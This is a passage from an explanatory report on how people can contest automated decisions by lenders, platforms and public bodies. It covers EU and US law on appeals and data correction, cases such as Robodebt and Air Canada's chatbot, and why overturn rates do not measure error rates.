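The deadline for correcting the decision passes before the deadline for replying, because the first runs from the decision and the second from the request. If she had waited until 20 March to complain, the deadline for correction would already have passed. A platform that waits for complaints will therefore often miss that deadline, and needs to check suspensions itself in the first few days. If it can't correct the decision, it must offer compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by no longer using the system.

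Article 11 does not pause a suspension during the review, but Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end an account. A platform that wants to suspend an account overnight for suspected fraud will therefore need someone on duty. Article 11 does not cover people who count as business users under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms.

Few workers can rely on any of this yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026) reported the next day that all but four had missed it. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have met parts of the directive. In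 late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not even published a draft. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a state passes its own law, so a driver in Germany still has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### Article 20 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is a regulation, so it binds platforms directly. According to the Council of the EU's text, Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge, after a platform removes a post, makes it less visible, stops it earning money or suspends an account. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. If the complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay". The article sets no deadline in days and, like Article 11, doesn't pause the decision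 in the meantime.

A user whose complaint fails can go to a certified outside body at little or no cost. That body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision doesn't bind the platform. Under the act, platforms must temporarily stop processing complaints from people who keep sending manifestly unfounded ones after a warning. Small firms are exempt from Article 20, but Article 12 still requires them to offer a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools.

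Under the DSA, platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that this doesn't require a human to read every complaint. They cite the preamble's statement that complaint-handling *systems* must be subject to human review. They would rather have well-paid experts study samples of decisions and improve the software, though they think someone who loses a whole account should generally be able to appeal to a person.

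Griffin and Stallman base part of their case on scale, since YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments in three months. But only complaints need an answer. If users appealed against 1% of those removals and each appeal took a minute, about 520 reviewers could handle them. Griffin and Stallman put the number of Facebook moderators at 15,000. Their stronger argument is that hurried reviewers would approve the software's decisions without properly checking them, which fits the evidence on automation bias.

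Their reading of the text is less convincing. The word "supervision" leaves room for someone who watches many cases at once, but Article 20 requires that the *decisions* on complaints not be solely automated. If software rejects a complaint that no one sees, that decision still looks solely automated, even if a person supervised the system. A platform could respect both parts of the sentence by letting software reverse obvious mistakes immediately and sending a complaint to a person before rejecting it. Strictly, the automatic reversals might still breach the rule, but the users who benefit would have little reason to object.

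### Chatbots in the help channel

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave Moffatt. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. In February 2024, fifteen months after Moffatt's first request, the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

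Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and because it was reasonable to rely on the answer, so the ruling doesn't make a firm liable for every wrong answer. The airline also failed to produce the contract terms it was relying on. A small claims decision from one Canadian province doesn't bind courts elsewhere, though its reasoning would be hard for most firms to rebut.

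If the lender's chatbot wrongly tells the freelancer that refusals are final, she will probably give up, and the lender will have no complaint to alert it to the error. Such an error could do more damage than one that costs the firm money. The chatbot should answer questions about people's rights with fixed wording that an employee has approved.

An automated system can do much of the work before a review. At any hour, it can ask the applicant which figure is wrong, collect the invoices, translate a message, issue a reference number and send the case to the right team. The reviewer should still receive the applicant's own words alongside any translation or summary, because a summary that omits "before tax" could change the result.

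The chatbot should hand over to a person whenever someone asks for one, disputes a decision, fails the identity check or mentions losing income or a home. The lender can test this the way it tests reviewers, by planting cases. It could send 50 invented messages a month, some badly spelled and none citing a law, and count how many reach an employee who can change a refusal.

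## Requests for correction: data, inferences and decisions

When the freelancer's complaint reaches an employee who can change the refusal, the employee first has to find out what went wrong. The lender may hold false data about her, its software may have drawn a false conclusion from true data, or its rules may not suit her case. Rectification, the correction of inaccurate personal data, only changes her file, so she also needs a new decision.

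### Three faults that can cause the same refusal

Her application scored 560 points and needed 600. Suppose €200 of the €250 in monthly debt repayments on her file belongs to someone with the same name. The formula subtracts 0.2 points for each euro, so removing the stranger's debt adds 40 points and she qualifies.

Suppose instead that the debts are hers, but her clients pay her in many small transfers, and a fraud model gives her a high score because it treats this pattern as a sign of invented income. The lender refuses anyone with a high fraud score. The score is an inference, meaning a conclusion that software draws about a person from other data. Her bank records contain nothing to correct, because every transfer is real. The lender has to compare the transfers with her invoices and withdraw the score.

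In the original example, the freelancer's bank data are correct and nobody suspects fraud, but a rule counts irregular earnings as zero. The lender has to make an exception for her, and rewrite the rule if it also gives wrong results for other freelancers.

| Fault | In her file | Repair | What leaves the fault in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | A stranger's debt | Correct the debt, then decide again | A new decision using the old figure |
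| Wrong inference | A fraud score based on real transfers | Check the conclusion and withdraw it | Correcting the bank data |
| Wrong decision on accurate data | A rule that ignores irregular earnings | Depart from the rule or change it | Running the same rule again |

She can't tell from most refusal letters which of these happened, so the lender has to make the diagnosis.

Some records are true but misleading. In *Data subject rights in the era of AI*, Silva Gomes (2025) gives the example of a creditor who brought proceedings against a person for a debt that turned out to be someone else's. A record of the proceedings is accurate, but a lender that sees only that record will draw the wrong conclusion. Silva Gomes would treat the record as incomplete, so the person could have the outcome added.

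### From the request to a new decision

The lender should record the request, its date and what the applicant disputes. Requests can easily get lost at this point. Prihartono (2026), in *ASIC Watch*, reports that the Australian bank Westpac answered 229 customers' requests for repayment relief late or not at all because of a fault in its online process. While they waited, some of these customers had their debts sold to collectors or received bad credit entries. A court ordered Westpac to pay A$26 million.

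Next, the employee retrieves the data and the version of the system used for the refusal. The ICO's draft guidance recommends a system that keeps an audit trail of the key decision points.

The employee then checks the disputed item at its source, which here is the creditor who reported the debt. The creditor can establish whose debt it is, while comparing the lender's file with the credit agency's report would only show that the lender had copied the stranger's debt accurately. Sometimes the source no longer exists. In a case from the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Case Studies General Accountability*, a witness asked an employer to correct a report on suspected plagiarism four years after the investigation. The employer couldn't check the alleged mistakes because the investigator's notes were gone.

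If the item is wrong, the lender corrects it and keeps the old value in a restricted record, because auditors need to see what the first decision relied on. If nobody can settle the question yet, the lender can add a note that she contests the item. She can also ask the lender to restrict its use of the data while it checks the item, as the ICO explains.

The lender must also tell whoever received the wrong data, and it should tell whoever supplied the data. If it corrects only its own copy, the next monthly update from the credit agency may restore the stranger's debt.

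After correcting the data, the firm has to make the decision again. *VI ZR 67/23* (2025), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), shows how harm can continue after a correction because others have already based decisions and scores on the data. A debt collector reported a man's unpaid electricity bill to the credit agency SCHUFA in July 2019, and SCHUFA deleted the entry that November. According to the man, his bank still did not restore his cancelled credit cards and continued to rate him as a poor risk in its internal score. Another card provider then dropped him after a negative report from the bank.

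In its reply, the lender should give the new decision and say what the reviewer checked. If it refuses her again, it should also explain why her invoices didn't change the result, or she will reasonably suspect that nobody read them.

Finally, the lender should compensate her for what she lost. If she borrowed the €6,000 elsewhere at 12% instead of the lender's 7%, she pays roughly €25 a month more at first, so a three-month delay costs her about €75. Other losses are harder to price. The German appeal court rejected the man's claim for damages because it didn't think he had described any real harm. The Bundesgerichtshof ruled that damage to his reputation as a borrower was enough and sent the case back for a new decision. EU law sets no minimum level of seriousness for the harm, but the person has to prove it. Westpac's repair programme refunded interest, waived debts and paid for non-financial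 losses. It cost A$1.7 million, or about A$7,400 a customer.

### Why a second run is not a review

The fastest way to decide again is to run the corrected data through the same system. This makes sense for the stranger's debt, since the freelancer would reach 600 points and get her loan without waiting for a reviewer. But if she complains about the rule on irregular earnings, rerunning the system will produce 560 again, because it will apply the same rule to the same transactions.

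A person who complains about an automated result may get a better one without learning why it changed. The Austrian credit agency KSV1870 gave a man a risk score of 403, meaning a 3.53% chance of default within a year, and an energy supplier rejected him within minutes. After he complained, the agency recalculated the score as 337, or 1.98%. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that no obvious change in the data explained the drop. He had no way of knowing whether the agency had corrected a mistake. Austria's data protection authority later held the automated scoring unlawful, although noyb (2025), the privacy group that represented him, notes that the decision wasn't final.

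An employee who presses "recalculate" and forwards the result hasn't reviewed anything. The EDPS considers a process equivalent to an automated one if the person accepts the output mainly because a system produced it.

The person who handles a challenge should have what any reviewer needs, plus a list of the system's known faults and the authority to depart from a rule. A reviewer who could only correct errors in the figures could not change a decision based on accurate figures. The ICO adds that the firm should record how the person carried out the review.

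If a reviewer approved the original refusal, somebody else should handle the challenge. The first reviewer would have to admit a mistake to help the applicant, and may read the file the same way again. But a colleague who reads the same file is likely to miss many of the same errors. In the earlier illustration, each reviewer missed 10% of the easy half of the 240 errors and 70% of the hard half. That makes 96 missed errors, 84 of them hard. A colleague of the same ability who read the same files would catch only 36 of the 96, because the first reviewer had already caught most of the easy ones. New evidence matters more than a new reviewer, because if the applicants' documents made every case easy, the colleague would catch about 86.

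### Time limits in the EU and the US

Article 16 of the GDPR requires firms to correct inaccurate personal data "without undue delay" and lets people have incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement. Under Article 12, the firm must tell the person what it has done within a month of receiving the request, though it can take up to two more months if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary. Article 19 requires the firm to tell each recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the firm refuses to act, it must give its reasons within a month and tell the person that she can complain to the regulator or go to court.

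A firm can reject requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. In March 2026 the EU's Court of Justice held that these can include requests people make to see their data only to obtain compensation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access*. Someone who asks a firm to remove a wrong debt from her file has another purpose, even if she also asks for compensation.

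In the US, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute entries in their credit reports. They complain to the credit agency, which must investigate free of charge and pass the dispute to the furnisher, the firm that supplied the entry. The furnisher must also investigate and report back to the agency.

| Step | GDPR | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the supplier of the data | No general deadline | Within five business days |
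| Finish and reply | One month, plus two for complex or numerous requests | Usually 30 days to investigate, plus up to 15 if the person sends more information, then five business days to report the result |
| If the firm can't verify the entry | Depends on the evidence | The agency must delete or change it |
| If the dispute remains | The person may be able to add a statement | The person can add a brief statement |
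| Tell recipients | All of them, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | If the person asks, employers from the past two years and others from the past six months |

Under the American rule on unverified entries, the applicant doesn't have to prove that the debt belongs to someone else, but how much this helps depends largely on what counts as verification. The agencies and furnishers exchange most disputes through an automated system, which replaces the applicant's letter with a code for something like "not his or hers". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argued in *Automated Injustice* (2009) that furnishers often just compare the code with their own records. If those records contain the error, the furnisher will confirm it. In 2012 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that the three largest agencies passed about 85% of disputes to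 furnishers, but might not include the documents people had sent by post.

Codes are a sensible way to sort millions of disputes, and a code may be enough to correct a wrong date. They work badly when someone else's debt appears on a person's credit file, because the proof is in the documents. The agencies have since added a way to attach documents, but this helps only if someone reads them. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), a US appeals court held that an agency can't always meet its duty to reinvestigate a dispute by repeating what the furnisher tells it.

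Neither the GDPR's rules on rectification nor the American dispute procedure requires the lender to reconsider a refusal after the data are corrected. If a reviewer approved the refusal, the applicant also has no right under Article 22 to contest it. She may have to apply again unless the lender chooses to reopen the case or another law entitles her to a review.

### Whether an inference can be inaccurate

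A fraud score is personal data, but lawyers disagree over whether the applicant can have it rectified. Several decisions support limiting the right to rectification to facts. LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021), a German state's data protection authority, says credit assessments are usually opinions, which courts and regulators generally can't review. In the plagiarism case, the Irish Data Protection Commission likewise said that opinions are generally not open to rectification. It suggested adding the witness's statement to the report, or erasing the report once the employer no longer needed it.

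*The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (Häuselmann and Custers, 2024) describes further support for the narrow view in two cases. In *YS*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person in an immigration case couldn't use rectification to change the authorities' legal analysis. In the SCHUFA case, the Court's Advocate General, who advises it before it rules, mentioned rectification only for the data that go into a credit score. The Court's judgment didn't address the point.

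Häuselmann and Custers argue that the right also covers inferences. They rely partly on *Nowak*, in which the same Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are personal data and that the right to rectification can apply to them. EU regulators' guidelines also apply the right to the output of profiling. Gratton (2020) gives the example of a profile that puts someone in a category that doesn't match her ability to do a task at work. The ICO, the UK regulator, also applies data rights to the result of a prediction in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* But it says that a record of an opinion is hard to call inaccurate if the record clearly shows that it is an opinion.

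Under *Nowak*, people can't have an assessment changed just because they dislike it. The Court judged accuracy by the purpose of the data, so a candidate's wrong answers were accurate evidence of what he knew. By the same test, the freelancer's €1,400 is a poor measure of whether she can repay a loan, even if the lender makes the figure literally true by labelling it "regular income". A lender shouldn't be able to avoid a correction by choosing a narrower label.

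Even if the right covers inferences, a person who asks for correction has to show that the inference is wrong. In *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), about the gender recorded for a refugee, the CJEU held that a public authority may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but only what it can reasonably require of the person. Häuselmann and Custers, writing before that judgment, point out that nobody can objectively verify a prediction about an event that hasn't happened.

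This difficulty applies to a default score much more than to a fraud score. Whether the freelancer invented her income is a question about the past, and the firm can check it against her invoices. But a person with a 3.53% risk of default who repays every instalment hasn't proved the score wrong, since more than 96% of people with that score are expected to repay. Proving it wrong would take evidence from many people. If only 20 of 1,000 borrowers with that score defaulted, instead of the expected 35, the scores would probably be too high. The agency can check this but the applicant can't, so making her prove that a forecast is wrong is unfair.

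She can sometimes avoid the argument by disputing the firm's right to make the inference or keep the data. noyb's *Data voodoo* describes a person who couldn't get an electricity contract because the credit agency CRIF had calculated a poor score from name, address, sex and date of birth, without any payment history. Austria's data protection authority held that CRIF had no legal basis for such scores, though the decision could still be appealed. *W292 2247003-1* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Bundesverwaltungsgericht, concerned a true entry about an old insolvency, which the credit agency had refused three times in 2019 to delete. The court held that keeping the entry had been unlawful from May 2019, when the public insolvency register stopped showing it, until February 2022. The man's claim for rectification failed, and the judgment came four and a half years after his first request.

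### Robodebt: the same wrong inference hundreds of thousands of times

Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which managers set staff targets for sending debt notices, also shows what happens when a public body corrects individual cases but leaves the underlying fault in place. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax data it used gave totals for longer periods. The scheme spread each total evenly over the fortnights, a method known as income averaging.

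Suppose a woman earns nothing for 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of A$500 in each. She then earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, averaging takes A$450 off every payment she received while unemployed. Over 13 fortnights, this creates a debt of A$5,850 that she doesn't owe. The yearly total is accurate, so a right to correct it would not help her.

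The department made recipients disprove the debts, which could mean finding payslips that were several years old. Some couldn't answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department was supposed to exclude or help some vulnerable people, but the markers that identified them often lapsed. Tribunals rejected averaging in many decisions, but a successful appeal removed only one person's debt, and the department went on sending other people debts calculated the same way.

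The Royal Commission, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that unlawful debts of A$1.73 billion were raised against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. *Accountability and justice*, which predates the Commission, adds that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, however, refers to more than 500,000 victims. The Commission also found that the scheme caused at least three known suicides.

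In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. The following year it reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging, according to the summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* describes the 2020 settlement, which included more than A$720 million in refunds and A$112 million in compensation for 400,000 people, an average of A$280 each. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval, which would bring the total cost to A$2.4 billion, more than all the debts it had claimed.

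By 2023 it was too late to assess each person's losses properly. The Commission thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and preferred higher welfare payments for everyone, according to SBS's *The Robodebt inquiry made this 'reluctant' call on victims' compensation*. Higher payments would help people on benefits now, but not former recipients who had found work.

### When one correction should start a search

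When the first tribunal rejected averaging, the department should have looked for other people affected, because the reason for the decision applied to everyone whose debt relied on the same method. Likewise, after each successful request for correction, a lender's reviewer should record the cause of the error and check whether it could have affected anyone who hasn't complained.

If an employee mistyped one number, the error probably affected only that applicant. A stranger's debt on the applicant's file needs a closer look, because a credit agency that matches people by name alone will have mixed up others too. If the cause is the way the fraud model treats small transfers, or the rule on irregular earnings, the lender should search the log for every refusal with that pattern.

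One successful request is often enough to justify this search. If only 15% of wrongly refused applicants ever get a correction, as in the earlier calculation, there are about seven wrongful refusals for each success. There may be many more when the first request arrives, since other applicants may not have sent theirs yet. Reading all 400 of a month's refusals of self-employed applicants costs €3,200 at €8 a file. If a late correction saves an applicant €300, half of the €600 loss assumed earlier, the savings exceed the cost of the search once it helps 11 people. The lender's audit suggested that about 80 of those 400 refusals were wrong.

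During the search, the lender should hold new refusals that depend on the suspected fault. Anyone authorized to order a search should have to record their reasons for not ordering one. Otherwise, the reviewer who finds the fault may fix one case and assume someone else will deal with the rest.

People shouldn't have to apply for a correction when the firm already knows they were affected. National Australia Bank reported payroll errors to the regulator in 2019 and traced them back to 2012. Sözcü's *14 yıl boyunca maaşları eksik yatıran dev banka 66 bin çalışanına rekor* reports that the bank is repaying 65,999 current and former staff a total of A$169 million, including A$34 million in interest. If the bank can't find someone, it will transfer their money to a government fund, where they can claim it later.

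Underpaid wages are easier to correct than a wrongly refused loan, because the bank can calculate what it owes and nobody is worse off for receiving it. A firm should make that kind of correction without waiting for the person to reply. A loan creates new obligations, and the applicant's circumstances may have changed, so the lender should write to her, admit the mistake and offer a new decision. It shouldn't ask her to send her bank statements again if it still has them.

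## What requests and their outcomes reveal

Suppose the lender's software sends refusals without prior approval, and 48 of the 240 wrongly refused applicants (20%) and 138 of the 2,760 rightly refused applicants (5%) ask for a review. All 186 requests reach a reviewer, who corrects 75% of the wrongful refusals among them and leaves the other decisions unchanged, so 36 people get a loan.

The overturn rate, the share of challenged decisions that change after review, is 36 out of 186, or 19%. The system's true error rate is 8%, and only 15% of the people it wronged get relief. A manager who mistook the overturn rate for the error rate would think the system makes more than twice as many errors as it does.

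### Why an overturn rate doesn't measure accuracy

Let *e* be the error rate, *a* the share of wrongly refused people who ask for a review, *b* the share of rightly refused people who ask, and *q* the share of wrongful refusals that reviewers correct when they see them. Then

overturn rate = q × a × e / (a × e + b × (1 − e))

Only *e* describes the system. The other quantities depend on who asks and how well reviewers work, so very different systems can have the same overturn rate. In each row below, the people who ask include 138 who were rightly refused.

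| Wrongful refusals | Wronged people who ask | Refusals corrected | Overturn rate | Wronged people who get relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (4%) | 48 (40%) | 36 | 19% | 30% |
| 240 (8%) | 48 (20%) | 36 | 19% | 15% |
| 480 (16%) | 48 (10%) | 36 | 19% | 7.5% |

The overturn rate can also change while the system stays the same. If the lender puts a "review my refusal" button in every letter, and 20% of rightly refused applicants use it too, reviewers get 600 requests and still correct 36 refusals, so the rate drops to 6%. It would also drop to 6% without the button if tired reviewers corrected only a quarter of the wrongful refusals they saw.

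To find the error rate, the lender needs to audit a random sample of its refusals, whether or not the applicants complained. Comparing the audit with the complaints log shows what share of wrongly refused applicants complain, and rechecking rejected complaints shows how many errors the reviewers missed.

A firm should audit approvals as well, because people rarely complain about a loan they shouldn't have received. Platforms have the same problem with harmful posts they leave up. When few posts break the rules, software can miss most of them and still have high overall accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, therefore interpret "accuracy" as precision, the share of removals that are right, and recall, the share of violating posts that the software finds. They estimate recall by sampling some groups of posts more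 heavily than others, which reduces the number that people have to label.

### Reversals as a minimum count of errors

Reversals do reveal the smallest number of errors a system can have made. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, turn this into a test. A firm has missed its target if

(1 − ε) × R / D > t

where R is the number of reversals, D the number of decisions, *t* the highest error rate the firm allowed itself in advance, and ε the share of reversals that don't reveal an error, such as goodwill gestures.

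If the lender had promised to keep wrongful refusals below 1%, its 36 reversals out of 3,000 (1.2%) would show that it had failed, unless more than six of them were goodwill gestures rather than corrections. The lender wouldn't need to hear from everyone it refused or wait for late complaints, because any further errors would only raise the count.

For this test, the lender has to count each reversal once, in the month of the original refusal. Otherwise, clearing a backlog in June would make June's refusals look worse than they were. Agarwal and colleagues also exclude reversals based on new evidence. For a lender, it makes sense to exclude a reversal based on a job the applicant found after the refusal, but excluding all new evidence would be too strict, because invoices that prove the income figure was wrong reveal an error.

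Passing the test proves nothing, because a lender can always pass by rejecting more requests. For the same reason, a lender should not pay its staff bonuses for a falling overturn rate.

Comparing reversals with the highest error rate that fits an audit's findings mostly tests the audit rather than the system. If the system gets worse, an accurate audit finds more errors and this upper limit rises, so the reversals stay below it.

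### Millions of complaints about online platforms

In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. TikTok did so in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, YouTube in 9.6% of 7.0 million, and the retailer Shein in 93.5% of about 515,000. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists newer reports, which the platforms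 published in August 2026.

These rates don't show that YouTube is more accurate than Shein. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, so it may receive more unfounded complaints, or it may be quicker to label complaints unfounded.

Maynard's totals don't separate complaints about automated decisions from the rest, and platforms label automation too inconsistently for their data to provide that breakdown. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined 630 million entries that eight platforms sent to the EU's public database in the same six months. TikTok marked 91% of its entries as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their own reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its entries as not automated, even though it made the decisions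 almost instantly. In *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, Drecksler (2026) reports that automated systems made 94.1% of TikTok's roughly 104 million removals without human review in the first half of 2026.

TikTok's figures also show why the denominator matters. Its 7.1 million reversals equal about 2.8% of the 259 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative under its terms. Yet it reports 97.6% precision for its automated moderation, which implies an error rate of only 2.4%. Reversals can't outnumber errors, so the two percentages most likely cover different decisions. Some complaints may concern older removals, or posts that TikTok left up after someone reported them. The database doesn't resolve the discrepancy, since it contains only 169 million such actions.

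Few users take a rejected complaint further. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes that users took to out-of-court bodies in the half-year, and the platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 that reached a decision. In the first half of 2025 the figure for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok was 52%. Neither percentage measures how many of the millions of rejected complaints were justified, because so few users went to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in most account suspension cases it doesn't get the content it needs to review the decision independently.

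### Medicare Advantage: few appeals, mostly successful

Medicare Advantage plans are the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for older people. Their insurers often require approval before a patient gets a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests (7.7%). Patients or their representatives appealed 11.5% of those denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. Insurers therefore fully or partly reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9% of all denials.

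The 80.7% applies only to denials that were appealed, so it doesn't establish that insurers wrongly denied 3.3 million requests. Nobody appealed the other 88.5% of denials, which could all have been right or all wrong. Even if every reversal corrected an error and every failed appeal deserved to fail, the share of all denials that were wrongful could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. It could also be below 9%, because KFF notes that some original requests may have lacked documents that arrived with the appeal. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but KFF's figures don't show how many denials it produced.

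Traditional Medicare requires advance approval for far fewer services. Its 2022 figures show how rankings can flip:

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Certain medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Equipment had by far the highest overturn rate but the fewest reversals per denial, perhaps because people appealed equipment denials only when they had an excellent case. A regulator choosing which service to inspect would pick equipment if it used the overturn rate and ambulances if it used reversals per denial, and either choice could miss the service with the most errors.

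### Who asks and who stays silent

Critics of appeal rights say that they mainly serve confident, well-informed people. Suppose that 48 of the lender's 240 wronged people ask for a review, and that 40 of those 48 come from the more confident half of the 240. Reviewers then correct 30 refusals in that half and six in the other. If human approval before the letters go out caught 50% of the wrong refusals, it would help about 60 people in each half, because nobody would have to ask.

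The appeal statistics above don't record education, income or confidence, so they can't be used to test this claim directly. There is better evidence that knowledge matters. In the Dutch survey described earlier, many people who hadn't complained about an unexplained decision didn't know that they could. Hughes, who runs Appeals Centre Europe, says in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that people use out-of-court bodies once they know about them. The centre received 128 disputes on the day it launched its latest report, its highest daily number from individuals. Hughes has an interest in promoting the service, and one busy day doesn't show who still didn't use it. But the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* also lists how platforms tell users about these bodies as one of five problem areas.

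Confidence is probably only part of the explanation. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials that people appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS. Members' confidence alone is very unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference, so the kind of denial and the insurer's procedure must matter too. Some people also can't respond even if they know their rights. For example, disability or distress kept some Robodebt recipients from answering letters.

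Firms partly control how much effort it takes to make a request. On 30 November 2026 the EU made binding Meta's promises to simplify complaints and the reporting of illegal content on Facebook and Instagram, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to comply. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) says the reporting tool must be reachable in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. A rise in complaints next spring would not be evidence that Meta's moderation had become worse, because complaining should also have become easier.

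The lender can investigate why some wrongly refused applicants don't ask for a review. A year of monthly 5% audits should include about 144 wrongful refusals, and the lender can check which of those applicants had asked for a review before it contacted them. It could, for example, compare how often phone and online applicants asked, and ask those who didn't why not. It could also send half of its refused applicants a form already filled in with the figures it used, and see whether more of the wrongly refused people in that half ask for a review.

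### From reversals to repairs

When reviewers reverse a decision, they need to record a cause that is specific enough to search for. "Customer sent more information" is too vague, but "system counted irregular earnings as zero" identifies a rule that someone can change. Staff can then look for causes that appear more often than expected given the number of affected applicants.

Suppose the lender's errors have these causes:

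| Cause | Wrongful refusals | Wronged people who ask | Reversals | Errors in a 5% audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings counted as zero | 80 | 32 | 24 | 4 |
| Short address history treated as a risk | 60 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All others | 100 | 12 | 9 | 5 |

Irregular earnings cause only a third more errors than short address histories, but they lead to eight times as many reversals. Freelancers can see that the lender has their income wrong, while someone who has recently moved to the country may not suspect that her address history counted against her. A lender that learned only from complaints would fix the income errors and might never notice the address ones. The random audit finds both in about the right proportion, though it takes several months of audits to be sure.

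Successful complaints also reveal only where a lender refused too readily, so a lender that retrained its system on complaints alone would keep making loans easier to get for the kind of people who complain. Records of unpaid loans and audits of approvals can show where it approved too readily.

Firms should correct the specific cause of wrongful refusals. If the system miscounts irregular earnings, the firm should change how it counts them rather than lower the pass mark for everyone. Lowering the pass mark makes sense only if wrongful refusals with many different causes cluster just below the current mark and the extra loans prove affordable.

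Before releasing the new rule, the lender can run it on old applications and have staff read the decisions that change. After the release, it can audit 100 refusals of self-employed applicants, which takes about 17 hours. Under the old rule, an audit of that size should have found 20 errors. If the new rule prevents 60 of the 80 wrongful refusals, the audit should find about six. A drop in complaints would be weaker evidence that the new rule works, because people may have given up.

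An audit doesn't improve decisions by itself. Agarwal and colleagues describe a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of draft opinions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on remands, the cases that come back for another decision.

### Records and measures

The lender needs one record that links each request to the original refusal. It should contain the evidence the applicant sent, the dates, the reviewer's reasons and any change to the system that followed. It should include requests that people abandoned or that failed an identity check, because these never appear in an overturn rate. It should also mark reversals made out of goodwill or because the lender's policy had changed.

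A few measures are enough for a monthly report:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a human | Days from the request until someone who can change the decision opens it | An automatic reply counts as contact |
| Time to correction | Days from the request until the new decision takes effect | Unanswered requests drop out of the average |
| Reversals by group | Per 100 refusals and per 100 requests | A low figure may mean that few people in the group ask |
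| Repeat faults | Reversals with a cause the lender had recorded as repaired | Vague causes hide repeats |
| Relief rate | Corrected refusals divided by the audit's estimate of wrongful ones | Small audits make it uncertain |

The slowest tenth of cases is more useful than the average for both waiting times. If the lender answers 90 requests in five days each and ignores ten others, the average for answered requests is still five days.

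### What safeguards cost

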